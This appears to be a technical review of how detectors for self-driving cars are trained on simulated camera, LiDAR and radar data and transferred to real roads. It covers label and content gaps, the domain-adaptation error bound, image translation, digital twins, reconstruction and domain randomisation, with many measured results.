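Walls, metal and roads can reflect radar waves much as a mirror reflects light. Suppose a wall runs 4 m to the left of the self-driving car and another car is 20 m straight ahead. A signal that bounces off the wall on its way to the other car and again on its way back seems to come from that car's mirror image, 8 m to the left and behind the wall. This false detection, called a ghost, has a plausible speed and moves as the real car does.

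CARLA's radar follows straight rays to the first surface they meet, so every moving return belongs to a real object in the scene. A detector trained on this data can learn to treat any cluster of moving returns as a road user. On a real street, it would then report ghosts, which are false objects created by reflected radar signals. According to *Synth It Like KITTI*, CARLA's radar also uses the same coarse vehicle outlines as the basic LiDAR by default.

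Stationary clutter such as manhole covers, guard rails and bridges can return strong radar signals, and a detector trained on few examples of it can mistake these signals for stopped cars. If the detector instead learns to ignore stationary returns, it may miss a real stopped car.

Nguyen and colleagues measured their driving gain from radar in CARLA, so it may not carry over in full.

### Different objects in different places

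Researchers can isolate the content gap by keeping the simulated sensor the same and changing only the traffic. *SceneGen* (2021) generated 250,000 scenes with each of several methods for placing vehicles and pedestrians, simulated the LiDAR the same way for all of them, and tested detectors trained on the scenes on real recordings. Detectors performed better when trained on scenes from a model that had learned placement from real traffic than on scenes from hand-written rules. Another method produced detectors that were nearly as good, even though it struggled to position vehicles correctly on the map. The paper attributes this to the method reproducing the real mix of classes, sizes and headings.

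Missing objects can harm a detector more than badly placed ones. Chen and Kuo (2026), in *Fixing the Twin, Not the Detector*, entered a competition for detectors trained only on simulated roadside LiDAR and tested at real intersections in Hannover and Los Angeles. The organisers' simulated copies of both sites had no walking pedestrians, and no bollards, bins, sign posts or shrubs. On real validation frames from Los Angeles, two thirds of the confident pedestrian detections were on this kind of clutter. When people are the only upright, person-sized clusters in the training data, the detector doesn't learn to tell a person from a bin.

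The median truck was also shorter in the simulated copy of the Los Angeles site, at 5.2 m compared with 7.8 m in reality. Simply enlarging the predicted truck boxes raised average precision for trucks by 7.6 points on the test set.

### A bound on the loss

Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2010), in *A theory of learning from different domains*, proved a general limit on how badly a model can do when it moves from a source domain S (here simulation) to a target domain T (here the road):

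ε_T(h) ≤ ε_S(h) + ½ · d(S, T) + λ

The model h gives a yes-or-no answer, such as whether a patch of an image contains a pedestrian. Its target error ε_T(h) is the share of real inputs it gets wrong, and its source error ε_S(h) is the share of simulated inputs it gets wrong.

The distance d(S, T) depends on the family of models under consideration, for example all networks of a given design. Take any two models from the family and compare how often they disagree on simulated inputs with how often they disagree on real ones. The distance is twice the largest difference that any pair produces:

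d(S, T) = 2 · max | P_S[h₁(x) ≠ h₂(x)] − P_T[h₁(x) ≠ h₂(x)] |

Researchers can approximate the distance between simulated and real sensor data without labels by training a classifier to tell the two apart. The more easily the classifier does this, the larger the distance.

The last term, λ, is the combined error ε_S(h*) + ε_T(h*) of h*, the single model that does best on both domains together.

On real inputs, the error rate of h is at most the error rate of h* plus the rate at which the two disagree. By the definition of d, that disagreement rate is at most d/2 higher on real inputs than on simulated ones. On simulated inputs, h and h* disagree only where at least one is wrong, which happens at most ε_S(h) + ε_S(h*) of the time. Adding these up gives the bound.

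Suppose a model is wrong on 2% of simulated patches, and the rate at which any two models disagree differs by at most 30 percentage points between simulated and real patches. Suppose also that the model with the lowest combined error is wrong on 1% of simulated patches and 3% of real ones. The upper bound on the first model's error on real patches is then 2 + 30 + 4 = 36%, so its true error there could be 3% or 35%.

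A developer cannot calculate λ, the lowest combined error a single model can reach on simulated and real data, without real labels. *Limitations of Post-Hoc Feature Alignment for Robustness* (2021) points out that most methods for matching the two domains ignore λ. But *A survey on domain adaptation theory* (2020) explains that bringing the domains closer may not help if no model does well on both. Contradictory labels can cause this. If the simulator labels a pedestrian behind a van and human annotators do not, any model that sees only the van must be wrong in one of the domains.

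A large network can usually tell rendered images from real ones, so the model family probably contains two models that agree on nearly all rendered images and disagree on nearly all real ones. Half the distance term is then close to 1, and the bound allows an error of 100%. *Limitations of Post-Hoc Feature Alignment for Robustness* shows that the bound can be uninformative even when λ is zero.

The theorem also covers only yes-or-no classification, so it leaves out errors in the position and size of a box. A developer would need experiments, not the theorem, to find out whether the windows, the noise or the missing bins caused the loss.

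### Measured losses

Training on video-game images dates from 2016, when researchers placed a program between *Grand Theft Auto V* and the graphics hardware and captured 25,000 labelled images in 49 hours. VIPER, a larger dataset from the same game, followed. In *RealDriveSim*, Jadon, Wang and colleagues (2025) recount this history and compare older datasets with their own, made in a commercial simulator. They trained the same image detector on each dataset and tested it on Cityscapes, a set of real European street images. The detector's mAP for 2D boxes was 9.9 after training on VIPER, 14.9 on SHIFT (a CARLA dataset) and 48.6 on RealDriveSim. Part of the difference arises because the VIPER-trained detector scored zero on three of the eight classes and the SHIFT-trained detector scored zero on two.

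Better graphics did not always lead to better results on real recordings. Jadon and colleagues also trained models to assign a class to every pixel and tested them on BDD100K, a set of American recordings. The model trained on the 2016 game images scored 43.7 (mean overlap with the true labels, out of 100), against 38.7 for RealDriveSim. Synscapes, a synthetic dataset designed to resemble Cityscapes, gave 35.4 on BDD100K, although it had the best score on Cityscapes. Jadon and colleagues attribute the game's higher score to its American setting. In that case, the benefit of a small content gap outweighed the harm from a large appearance gap.

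For 3D detection, they simulated the same type of LiDAR as KITTI's and trained a detector called SECOND on the output. Its average precision for real cars was 16.5, compared with 76.2 for the same detector trained on KITTI. The gap was smaller on a score based on each car's 2D position in the image and its heading, at 67.7 against 89.3. The detector therefore found many of the cars but often failed to give them a 3D box with the required 70% overlap.

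| Simulated training data | Real test data | Trained on simulation | Trained on real data | What else differs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jadon and colleagues | KITTI cars | 16.5 | 76.2 | places, traffic, box rules |
| *Synth It Like KITTI*, CARLA's full-size boxes | KITTI cars | 37.3 | 82.9 | places, traffic, box rules |
| *Synth It Like KITTI*, boxes shrunk like human labels | KITTI cars | 62.8 | 82.9 | places, traffic |
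| Huch and colleagues | the same race runs | 38.2 | 52.0 | trackside objects, labelling errors |

The two *Synth It Like KITTI* rows use identical point clouds. Changing only the box sizes recovered 25 of the 46 points lost, so more than half of that loss came from the labels. The 60-point loss for RealDriveSim probably also comes partly from its labels.

The race experiment is the closest to a direct comparison for LiDAR, because the positions, headings and type of car are the same in the real and simulated versions. Training on simulated data lowered the score by 14 points, about a quarter of the real-trained score. The loss appeared at close and long range but not between 33 and 67 m. Some of it may come from label errors, because the real boxes relied on GPS and were visibly off in some frames, once by about 0.8 m. A detector trained on real data can learn these errors and score better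 against test labels that share them.

*Mind the Domain Gap* (2025) argues against comparing simulated and real data from different places, because the result combines sensor noise, flaws in the virtual scene and the network's behaviour in one number. It proposes simulating sensors in 3D models of real streets and comparing the results with point clouds recorded on those streets.

Chen and Kuo's results show that labels can matter a lot even when the simulated place copies the real one. After many corrections, their winning entry for Hannover reached an mAP of only 20.5. In comparable frames from the same site, 21% of the labelled cars and 36% of the labelled trucks contained no laser points, so no detector could have found them. A third of the "person" labels were boxes the size of a bicycle with its rider.

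For cameras, the nearest equivalent to the race experiment is the work of Lim and colleagues. Their detector reached an mAP of 6.86 when trained on raw renderings of recorded drives and 37.59 when trained on the recordings themselves. They also measured the effect of changing location, using only real data. A detector trained on data from other parts of South Korea scored 39.98 in the target districts, while one trained on data from those districts scored 48.83, despite having about half as many training frames. With a second detector, the loss was about 5 points instead of 9. A sim-to-real comparison that also changes the location can therefore include a loss of this size that the simulator did not cause.

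## Making simulated sensor data more realistic

A developer can alter simulated sensor data to make it more like real recordings, then train the detector on it with the simulator's original labels. The methods for altering the data all learn from real recordings, so their value depends on whether they need less labelled real data than they save, as well as on whether the labels still fit the altered data.

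### Predicting which laser beams return

A return model deletes the simulated points that a real sensor would probably have missed.

*LiDARsim* (Manivasagam, Wang and colleagues, 2020) builds 3D copies of streets and vehicles from the recordings of a fleet of cars, then re-creates the moments of real scans and casts rays into the scene. Each simulated scan is a grid with 64 rows, one per laser, and 2,048 columns, one per direction. For each cell, a network predicts the probability that the beam returns, based on the distance, the angle at which the beam meets the surface and how strongly that surface reflected when the fleet first scanned it. The network is trained to match the real scan of the same moment. To make a scan for training perception models, the software keeps each point at random with its predicted probability, so a point on a car window with a probability of, say, 0.2 is kept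 about one time in five.

The real scans had about 10% fewer points than the simulated ones. The table shows average precision for vehicles on real scans after training on 100,000 scans of each kind.

| Training scans | Average precision |
|---|---|
| Simulated, every beam returns | 69.2 |
| Simulated, 10% of points deleted at random | 69.4 |
| Simulated, with the learned return model | 71.6 |
| Simulated, with the exact return pattern of the real scans | 72.3 |
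| Real | 75.2 |

The learned model recovers 2.4 of the 6 points lost, and a perfect one would recover only 3.1. Vehicle shapes mattered more. The score fell from 71.6 to 65.9 when Manivasagam and colleagues replaced their 25,000 vehicles, rebuilt from recordings, with 140 hand-designed ones.

In a comparison on KITTI, a model trained on data from their simulator scored 73.7, against 42.2 with an improved version of CARLA's LiDAR and 80.0 with KITTI's own recordings. But they built the vehicles for this test from KITTI's labelled data, which gave their simulator an advantage over CARLA.

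CARLA has no data on how real surfaces reflect lidar beams. *Learning to Simulate Realistic LiDARs* (Guillard, Vemprala et al., 2022) gets this information from camera images. Its network, RINet, trains on pairs of real images and lidar scans, which need no hand labels. For each pixel, it predicts whether a beam hitting that spot would return, and with what intensity. The software runs RINet on CARLA's rendered image, projects the simulated points into that image, deletes those that land on "no return" pixels and assigns the predicted intensity to the rest.

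The return output is trained with an absolute-error loss, so it learns to predict the median. If a type of window returned nothing in 80% of the training frames, the best output is zero, and the software deletes every point on it. The prediction also omits random point losses unrelated to the surface, so Guillard and colleagues simulate them by deleting 45% of the points at random, CARLA's default rate.

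They tested this on segmentation, in which a model marks the laser points that belong to vehicles. On real Waymo scans, the overlap with the true labels was 45.7 after training on CARLA's raw scans, 53.1 after adding random deletion and 59.4 after also adding RINet. Training on real scans gave 84.8, so about two thirds of the gap remained. Random deletion accounted for more than half of the gain here, although it had slightly worsened the race-car results of Huch and colleagues. The best deletion rate also varies, and deleting 10% instead of 45% raised the RINet score to 62.6.

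The predicted intensities also helped, as the score fell from 59.4 to 55.9 without them. In *Synth It Like KITTI*, intensities from a hand-written formula had made a detector worse on real data, so it seems to matter that RINet learned its values from a real sensor.

RINet is trained on photographs but applied to renderings, and it can misjudge a surface that the renderer draws badly. It covers only the area in front of the car, and night images give it little information. It also only removes points. A real beam can pass through a window and hit the seat behind it, but if the simulated window blocked the ray, RINet cannot add the missing points on the seat.

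Research on return patterns continues. *DRUM* (2026) translates simulated scans with a diffusion model, a type of generator explained below, and reports that mismatched missing returns make the output unstable unless the method handles them explicitly. Its tests cover segmentation, not detection. For a sensor fixed at the roadside, *Winning Solution to UrbanTwin Sim2Real LiDAR Challenge 2026 (V2X-Real Track)* (2026) uses unlabelled scans of the site to decide which beams get no return.

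### Translating images without pairs

For cameras, the oldest of these methods is to train a network to redraw rendered images in the style of real ones. Simulated scenes have no matching real photographs, so the network trains on unpaired data, with one set of labeled rendered images and another of unlabeled real images. Each redrawn image keeps the label of its original.

Most such translators are generative adversarial networks, in which two networks train against each other. The translator G redraws a rendered image, and the discriminator D tries to tell redrawn images from real ones. In one common version, the two minimise

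L_D = E_real[(D(x) − 1)²] + E_sim[D(G(x))²]

L_G = E_sim[(D(G(x)) − 1)²]

The discriminator learns to output 1 for real images and 0 for redrawn ones, while the translator learns to redraw images so that the discriminator outputs 1. With this training alone, the translator could ignore its input and produce any realistic street. Each image is therefore also translated to the other style and back, and a cycle-consistency loss penalises any difference from the original.

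In 2018, Bewley, Rigley and colleagues at the self-driving company Wayve used this method to put a simulator-trained driving model on a real road, as described in *Learning to Drive from Simulation without Real World Labels*. They used about 60,000 images with steering labels from a cartoon-like simulator and about 58,000 images without steering labels from a real car.

One image translator turns a simulated or real image into a shared internal code, from which it can draw the scene in either style. The steering network reads this code, so on the road the car only has to encode its camera image, without drawing a simulated version. The steering error also trains the translator, which pushes it to keep the information that matters for steering.

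On a private rural lane, the car drove 3 km without the safety driver intervening. A model trained in the simulator and used directly on real images needed an intervention every 9 m. A model trained on translated images, but without the shared code, needed one every 28 m, compared with every 23 m when the wheel was simply held straight. The cycle-consistency loss was the most important part, since the steering error on recorded images tripled without it.

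The test covered only one 250 m lane, driven at 10 km/h with no other traffic, and the unlabelled images came from the same lane. Low steering error on recordings was also a poor predictor of driving performance. The model that needed help every 28 m had about half the steering error of the successful one, when averaged evenly over steering angles.

Bewley and colleagues then tested the car on quiet residential streets in Cambridge and found that it could drive only if the translation was right. When the translator turned a parked car into footpath, the safety driver had to take over.

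### Semantic flipping

Turning a car into footpath is an example of semantic flipping, in which a translator changes an image's content as well as its appearance. This is a serious problem for training data because the simulator's label still describes the original scene. *Image Translation with Kernel Prediction Networks for Semantic Segmentation* (2025) points out that pixel labels become wrong wherever this happens.

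The cause is the content gap. *Semantically Robust Unpaired Image Translation for Data with Unmatched Semantics Statistics* (2020) explains that adversarial training pushes translated images to match the real ones statistically. If the two sets contain different things, the translator can only match them by changing the content.

Suppose pedestrians appear in 60% of the simulated images, because the developer staged many hazards, but in only 20% of the real ones. If the translator keeps every pedestrian and the discriminator sees equal numbers of real and translated images, 75% of the images with pedestrians will be translated ones, which gives the discriminator an easy clue. The translator can remove this clue by erasing the pedestrians from two thirds of the images that contain them, leaving their labels as boxes around empty pavement. The adversarial loss rewards each erasure, but other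 losses penalize it, so a real translator would erase fewer.

A detector trained on those images learns to report people where none are visible, as does one trained with labels for hidden pedestrians. It is as bad for the translator to add a pedestrian to an empty street, because the added pedestrian has no box and the detector learns to treat a visible person as background.

Cycle consistency does not prevent an image translator from changing one kind of object into another, as *Unpaired Image Translation via Vector Symbolic Architectures* (2022) notes. A translator that turns every simulated pedestrian into a litter bin, and every bin back into a pedestrian, returns the original image and passes the check.

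That paper's method, VSAIT, encodes image features as very long vectors and requires that the source content be recoverable from the translated version. An earlier translator, EPE, uses the renderer's intermediate images, which record the geometry and material at each pixel, so it needs access to the renderer. EPE can still change a scene's content. *CARLA2Real* reports that it removed palm trees when translating *Grand Theft Auto V* into the style of Cityscapes, presumably because the European streets in Cityscapes have few of them.

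Removing a palm tree does not harm a car detector, but removing a motorcycle does. Rare classes such as motorcycles are the ones developers most often overrepresent in simulated scenes, so the most useful simulated data may also be the most prone to flipping.

### Diffusion models guided by the simulator

Newer translators are diffusion models. In training, software adds random noise to real images and the network learns to predict the noise. To generate an image, the network starts from pure noise and removes it in steps. A diffusion model trained on large image collections can already generate realistic street images, so the developer's task is to make it produce one particular street.

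The simulator provides the guidance: its rendered image, the depth of every pixel and the class of every pixel. A popular design called ControlNet leaves the large model frozen and trains a partial copy of it for each kind of guidance. If h is the signal at some layer of the frozen model and r_k is the output of the copy for guidance k, the model continues with

h′ = h + r_image + r_depth + r_class

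Depth determines where each surface is, class determines what it is, and the rendered image indicates its colour and texture. The simulator's bounding boxes should still be correct for the output image or video.

Translating simulated video with weak guidance can be worse than not translating it at all. *NeuralSRender* (Lu, Liao and colleagues, 2026) translated CARLA videos with a video diffusion model, trained an image detector on the results and tested it on real nuScenes-style images. The scores are average precision for 2D boxes, counting a detection as correct if it overlaps the true box by at least half.

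| Training images | Average precision |
|---|---|
| Raw CARLA renderings | 35.1 |
| Translated, guided by depth only | 30.9 |
| Translated, guided by edges only | 37.4 |
| Translated, guided by surface colour only | 38.1 |
| Translated, guided by depth, surface direction, colour and two material maps | 40.6 |

A diffusion model fills in any detail that its guidance does not specify. Depth does not specify colours or road markings, and Lu and colleagues found that guiding with depth alone often produced wrong objects and over-smooth surfaces. A commercial model guided by edges sometimes added objects that were not in the scene, possibly because the edges in a rendering include shadow outlines.

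Lu and colleagues trained their model in two stages. It first learned to follow the guidance on synthetic videos, for which the renderer's maps are exact. They then froze the part that processes the guidance and trained the model on real appearance, using 5,819 real clips with maps estimated by another network. When they mixed both kinds of data in a single stage, the model sometimes drew the front of a car where its rear should be. The car's bounding box would still be in the right place, but its heading would be wrong by 180°. A planner using a detector trained on such images could then predict that a car will drive the wrong way.

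The real clips needed no labels, which is a clear advantage. But Lu and colleagues did not train the same detector on real images, so it is unclear how much of the gap their 5.5-point gain closed.

### Rebuilding Korean drives in a digital twin

The digital-twin study by Lim and colleagues from October 2026, which calls its method DT-R2S2R, does make that comparison. The digital twin is a simulator with copies of the roads, buildings and terrain of two urban districts, Sangam and Pangyo. Lim and colleagues had 134 labelled training drives there, with about 24,000 frames, and rebuilt them as follows:

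1. They placed each drive in the simulator using the car's satellite positioning and discarded any drive that left the mapped area.
2. They replaced each labelled car, bus and truck with a model from the simulator's library. Five candidates of similar size went forward, and the one that looked most like the photographed vehicle won.
3. They searched for the sensor position and tilt that brought the corners of the simulated boxes closest to those of the real ones. The remaining error averaged 57 cm per corner.
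4. They rendered every frame and trained a diffusion model to turn the rendering into the real photograph of the same moment, with guidance from the rendered image, depth and classes. Distant vehicles got extra weight in the loss, because they cover few pixels.

The main difference from the translators above is that this model trains on pairs, which give it a correct answer for every pixel and make it less likely to change the content. Lim and colleagues compared image sets by Fréchet inception distance, which is lower when a trained network extracts more similar features from the two sets. The raw renderings scored 101.3 against the real images, VSAIT's output 85.1 and the new translator's output 12.7.

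They first took detectors trained on real images and tested them on three versions of the held-out drives. The percentages are each detector's mAP as a share of its mAP on real images.

| Detector | Real images | Raw renderings | Translated renderings |
|---|---|---|---|
| FCOS3D | 52.2 | 24.8 (47.5%) | 32.0 (61.3%) |
| DETR3D | 53.4 | 30.8 (57.6%) | 37.0 (69.2%) |
| PETR | 60.4 | 31.1 (51.4%) | 35.5 (58.7%) |

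Translation helped every detector, but the best one still lost 30% of its score. Part of this loss comes from vehicles that the reconstruction slightly misplaced, because detections are scored against the original labels.

The second test did the reverse, training FCOS3D on generated images and testing it on real ones from all regions. Training on translated renderings gave an mAP of 33.94, compared with 37.59 for real recordings and 6.86 for raw renderings. Translation leaves the scenes and vehicles unchanged, so the improvement is strong evidence that appearance caused most of the gap between raw renderings and real recordings. Lim and colleagues also replaced real frames with their translated copies in steps, keeping the total number of frames fixed.

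| Real frames | Translated frames | mAP | nuScenes detection score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0% | 37.59 | 49.26 |
| 90% | 10% | 37.67 | 49.22 |
| 75% | 25% | 36.68 | 48.61 |
| 50% | 50% | 36.13 | 48.06 |
| 25% | 75% | 34.84 | 47.37 |
| 10% | 90% | 34.30 | 47.04 |
| 0% | 100% | 33.94 | 45.93 |

Replacing every real frame with its translated copy lowered the mAP by 3.65 points, or a tenth. Adding the translated copies to the full set of real frames raised the mAP slightly, to 38.60.

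The third test added 28,000 frames from driving scenarios that exist only in the simulator. Lim and colleagues rendered these in the same two districts, passed them through the trained translator, and tested on real images of the target districts. The oracle is a comparison model trained on labelled real data from those districts.

| Training data | DETR3D | PETR | DETR3D, objects 30–50 m away |
|---|---|---|---|
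| Real, target districts (oracle) | 48.83 | 55.23 | 29.86 |
| Real, other regions | 39.98 | 50.59 | 23.56 |
| Simulator-only scenes, translated | 29.39 | 34.41 | 15.25 |
| Simulator-only and rebuilt scenes, translated | 45.50 | 49.07 | 27.45 |
| All translated scenes plus real data from other regions | 51.02 | 55.79 | 33.55 |

Simulator-only scenes reached about 61% of the oracle's mAP. With the rebuilt scenes added, DETR3D reached 93% and PETR 89%.

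### How much real data the digital twin saves

Lim and colleagues stress that the detector reaches 93% of the oracle's score without training on any image of the target districts. But the translator trained on real images of those districts, and the rebuilt scenes take their vehicles from the labelled boxes in the same recordings, so the method as a whole still needs real data from there. A developer who has the 134 labelled drives can train a detector on them directly and get the oracle's 48.83, which is better than the method's 45.50 and takes much less work.

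The simulator-only scenes are the closest test of a district without labelled recordings. The simple alternative of training on labelled real data from other regions did better than the method on these scenes, with an mAP about 11 points higher for DETR3D and 16 points higher for PETR. Even this test favours the method, because the translator had seen the districts, and about half of the simulated drives in Pangyo shared streets with the recorded ones.

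The rebuilt scenes also have an advantage because the translator trained on exactly those frames, with the real photographs as targets. Its versions of them may therefore be closer to the originals than its versions of a new street would be. That would help explain why the replacement table shows a loss of only a tenth, while detectors lost 31 to 41% on translated versions of drives that the translator had not trained on. The two tests also differ in other ways, so this is only a partial explanation.

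The detector in the last row of the table also outperforms the oracle, but it was trained on about 99,000 frames, including 47,000 labelled real ones from other regions, while the oracle was trained on 24,000. The natural comparison is with a detector trained on all the real data, from the target districts and elsewhere, which the table does not include.

The method could still save labelling if a translator trained in one place works in another. To test this, one could train the translator on Sangam, use it to generate data for Pangyo, and test the detector on real images from there. Lim and colleagues did not run that experiment.

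### Rendering new views of recorded drives

A developer can also turn a recorded street into a simulation instead of translating a simulated one. Software takes the images and laser scans from a real drive, the exact sensor positions and a tracked box for every moving object, and fits a 3D model of the scene until renderings from the original positions match the recording. It models the background and each moving object separately, so the developer can shift the recording car into the next lane, or move or remove another vehicle. The software then renders new sensor data, with boxes that match the edited scene.

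Two kinds of model are common. A neural radiance field is a network that gives the colour and density at any point in space, and the renderer queries it many times along each ray. Gaussian splatting represents the scene as many soft, semi-transparent blobs, each with a position, shape, opacity and colour. Graphics hardware can draw these much faster than it can render a neural radiance field.

The renderer calculates the distance a laser beam measures by averaging the distances of the blobs along it, weighted by how much each contributes. This can put a point in empty space. If a beam grazes the edge of a van, with 60% of the weight on the van at 20 m and 40% on a wall at 30 m, the average is 24 m. *Instant LiDAR* (Kang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) computes the spread of the distances, about 5 m in this example, and discards returns where it is too large.

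*UniSim* (2023) is an influential early system of the neural-field type. As with the digital twin, each simulated drive was built from a real one. A camera-based detector trained only on 79 simulated drives did better on real images than one trained on all the real data, probably because the simulated set contains viewpoints that the original cars never had.

NeuRAD took a similar approach. *URL-Sim* (Qian, Feng and colleagues, 2026) describes slow rendering as the main obstacle to using either system at scale. Systems based on Gaussian splatting, such as SplatAD (2025), are much faster but mostly treat moving objects as rigid. This works for a van but not for a pedestrian, whose legs move relative to her body. *URL-Sim* attaches a pedestrian's Gaussian blobs to a jointed body model, with a starting pose estimated from the camera images, and uses a small network to learn how cyclists change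 shape. Each blob also stores the probability that a beam hitting it does not return, which builds the return model into the scene.

Kang and colleagues measured how far reconstructed scans are from real ones. They took a detector trained on real Waymo scans and ran it on six reconstructed drives, using frames left out of the reconstruction. They then moved the virtual sensor 3 m to the left, about one lane. The table gives the detector's average precision on scans from their system and four earlier ones.

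| Scans | Vehicles | Pedestrians | Vehicles, 3 m to the left | Pedestrians, 3 m to the left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real | 67.1 | 59.1 | none exist | none exist |
| NuRec | 44.5 | 25.0 | 24.7 | 5.3 |
| LiDAR-GS | 43.9 | 15.4 | 34.1 | 12.0 |
| SplatAD | 43.8 | 22.5 | 25.8 | 11.0 |
| LiDAR-EVS | 41.9 | 27.0 | 35.7 | 21.2 |
| Instant LiDAR | 52.4 | 33.6 | 43.4 | 26.6 |

Even the best system lost more than a fifth of the vehicle score and over two fifths of the pedestrian score before the sensor moved. Every system lost more after the move, and with NuRec, an NVIDIA product, almost no pedestrians were detected from the new position. Some of that further drop may be genuine, because a labelled object can be hidden from a sensor in the next lane. There were only 24 unseen frames, so small differences between systems mean little.

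These results limit what reconstruction can add to a training set. Views closest to the recording are the most accurate but add the least, since the developer already has the recording, and accuracy falls for the more useful views from another lane. *CARLA-GS* (2026) reports that Gaussian scenes tear when rendered from unseen angles, especially on nearby vehicles, and replaces those vehicles with complete models generated from close-up images. A detector trained on torn vehicles could learn the tears as a feature of vehicles, just as one trained on game-engine images can learn their clean panels.

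Reconstruction has become much faster. Kang and colleagues' system reconstructs a Waymo drive in 66 seconds, compared with 80 minutes for NuRec, because a trained network predicts the blobs directly instead of fitting them to each scene. It still needs accurate boxes for moving objects. Kang and colleagues did not train a detector on its output, so it is unknown whether the faster reconstructions make useful training data. Others use reconstruction mainly for testing. *Cam2Sim* (Jannussi and Carste, 2026) converts recorded drives into CARLA scenarios with realistic camera views. With these views, a driving model behaved more as it did on the real road than it did with CARLA's own graphics.

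A variant that takes less work inserts new objects into an otherwise unchanged recording. *SynthDrive* finds photographs of rare objects by text search, turns each into a 3D model in about 30 seconds, estimates the lighting of the recorded street and places the object where it will not collide with anyone. Adding such data to a real training set raised average precision from 72.4 to 76.5 for warning tripods and from 24.3 to 27.4 for folding A-frame signs. Only the inserted object can look artificial, because the rest of each image is real, but the method needs labelled recordings.

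## Transferring a detector without labelled real data

A developer with no labelled recordings can vary the simulated training data or start from a model pretrained on real photographs. The developer can also train on the unlabelled recordings a test car collects as it drives. This exposes the detector to real streets, but something other than a human annotator has to supply the labels.

### Randomising the simulator

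Domain randomization gives up realism and varies textures, lighting and layout so widely that a real street becomes one more variation. In *Training Deep Networks with Synthetic Data* (2018), Tremblay, Prakash and colleagues placed up to 14 car models at random positions and angles, covered them in random photographs, lit them with up to 12 random lamps and pasted them over another random photograph. They also scattered cones, spheres and other shapes around the scene to teach the detector to ignore irrelevant objects and cope with partly hidden cars.

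Three image detectors were trained on 100,000 of these pictures and tested on the larger, mostly complete cars in KITTI. The same detectors were also trained on Virtual KITTI, a simulated copy of some of KITTI's streets. Two detectors did better with the random pictures (71.5 against 64.6, and 46.3 against 36.1), and the strongest did slightly worse (78.1 against 79.7). In a separate test of which variations helped, lighting and texture mattered most. A detector trained with every variation scored 73.7, compared with 67.6 when the lighting was fixed and 69.0 without random textures on the cars. Removing the loose shapes lowered the score by only about one point.

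A detector can recognise a large car from its shape alone. A car 15 pixels tall is little more than a smudge, and the best evidence that it is a car may be that it sits in a lane behind other cars. Random layouts remove that evidence. Prakash, Boochoon and colleagues (2018), in *Structured Domain Randomization*, kept the random appearance but restored the layout. Their generator first draws a scenario s, such as a suburban four-lane road with a pavement, then global settings g such as the road's curves and the sun's position, then the lanes and pavements c, and finally the objects o that belong on each:

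p(scene) = p(s) · p(g | s) · Πᵢ p(cᵢ | g) · Πⱼ p(oⱼ | cᵢ)

Plain randomization places objects without regard to lanes. The table gives average precision for cars in real KITTI images. KITTI's "hard" level adds small and heavily hidden cars to the easier ones.

| Simulated training images | Easy | Moderate | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain randomization, 25,000 | 56.7 | 38.8 | 24.0 |
| Virtual KITTI, 21,000 | 70.3 | 53.6 | 39.9 |
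| *Grand Theft Auto V*, 200,000 | 68.0 | 52.6 | 42.1 |
| Structured randomization, 25,000 | 77.3 | 65.6 | 52.2 |

Increasing the training set from 1,000 to 100,000 images raised plain randomization's score on the hard level only from 20.6 to 25.6, while 1,000 structured images gave 43.7. On a subset of the KITTI images, a detector trained on the structured set scored 52.5, compared with 45.6 for one trained on 70,000 labelled real images from BDD100K and 88.8 for one trained on KITTI itself.

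Randomising something the developer already knows can also reduce accuracy. *SynthRender and I-AsSET* (2026), on detecting industrial parts, found that random lighting and materials helped, but so did matching the virtual camera's parameters exactly to the real camera's. Exact parameters should matter more for 3D detection from driving images, because a random focal length breaks the relation between a car's apparent size and its distance. Random textures may also not help when the simulation already resembles the target. In *Synthetic Data Matters* (2025), which trained models to outline buildings, random textures raised the overlap with the true outlines by 0.14 to 0.20 at three sites that differed from the training data and lowered it by 0.01 at a site that resembled it.

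Hofmeijer and colleagues cite several studies in which increasing variation improved transfer more than increasing visual realism did. They also note that nobody can list in advance everything a deployed detector will encounter, so wide variation does not guarantee successful transfer.

For LiDAR, Chen and Kuo randomly varied the simulated scans where they could not match real ones exactly. They deleted up to 70% of the points at random to imitate distant vehicles, and moved whole scenes up or down by up to 0.8 m because the real ground is not at the simulated height. Four truck detectors trained on the shifted scenes each added between 0.7 and 5.7 points to the entry's average precision for trucks on the test set.

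*Winning Solution to UrbanTwin Sim2Real LiDAR Challenge 2026 (V2X-Real Track)* describes a more direct way to handle the ground. The real sensor is tilted by about 6.5°, so road 30 m away appears about 3.4 m off the level plane of the simulated scenes. The software fits a plane to the ground points of each real scan and rotates the scan to make that plane level. On real scans set aside for development, this raised mAP from 15.8 to 37.2 without changing the detector. If a developer can measure a difference from the real scans themselves, removing it is probably better than training the detector to tolerate it.

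### Starting from a model pretrained on real images

An image detector consists of a backbone, which turns pixels into features, and a head, which turns features into boxes. Developers usually initialize the backbone with weights learned on large collections of real photographs, such as ImageNet, which has one label per picture, or COCO, which has boxes around everyday objects.

*On Pre-Trained Image Features and Synthetic Images for Deep Learning* (2017) proposed freezing the backbone and training only the remaining layers on rendered images, which prevents artificial textures from altering the features learned from photographs. Tremblay and colleagues later found that freezing the backbone was harmful when they trained on randomized images. In *Analysis of Training Object Detection Models with Synthetic Data* (2022), a detector with a fully frozen backbone scored at least five points below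 versions that retrained more layers, and the best version retrained everything.

Much larger pretrained models have made freezing the backbone more attractive. *DINOv3* (2025) trains a backbone on unlabelled images, and a detector built on its frozen features set a new state of the art on COCO. The detector's lead was larger on COCO-O, which tests detectors on images unlike their training data. *The Constant Eye* (2026) uses the same frozen backbone in a driving system and trains only a small adapter and the planner.

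Model size explains much of this. *Large Self-Supervised Models Bridge the Gap in Domain Adaptive Object Detection* (Lavoie, Mahmoud and Waslander, 2025) reports results for detectors trained on Cityscapes and tested on American images from BDD100K, a shift between two real datasets. The detectors used DINOv2, the predecessor of DINOv3, in several sizes. A small version scored 37.3 with its weights frozen and 43.9 when they were trained at a hundredth of the head's learning rate. The same retraining raised a large version from 45.7 to 50.0. The largest version, with 1.1 billion parameters, scored 51.1 while frozen, which was higher than either smaller version scored even after retraining.

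The best evidence on the step from simulation to reality comes from *Align and Distill* (Kay, Haucke and colleagues, 2024). They trained three detectors on Sim10k, 10,000 images from *Grand Theft Auto V* with boxes around cars, and tested them on the cars in Cityscapes without training on any Cityscapes images. A detector that started from ImageNet weights scored 61.4, and the same detector scored 76.8 when it started from COCO weights. A detector with a vision transformer, a newer type of backbone, scored 81.7.

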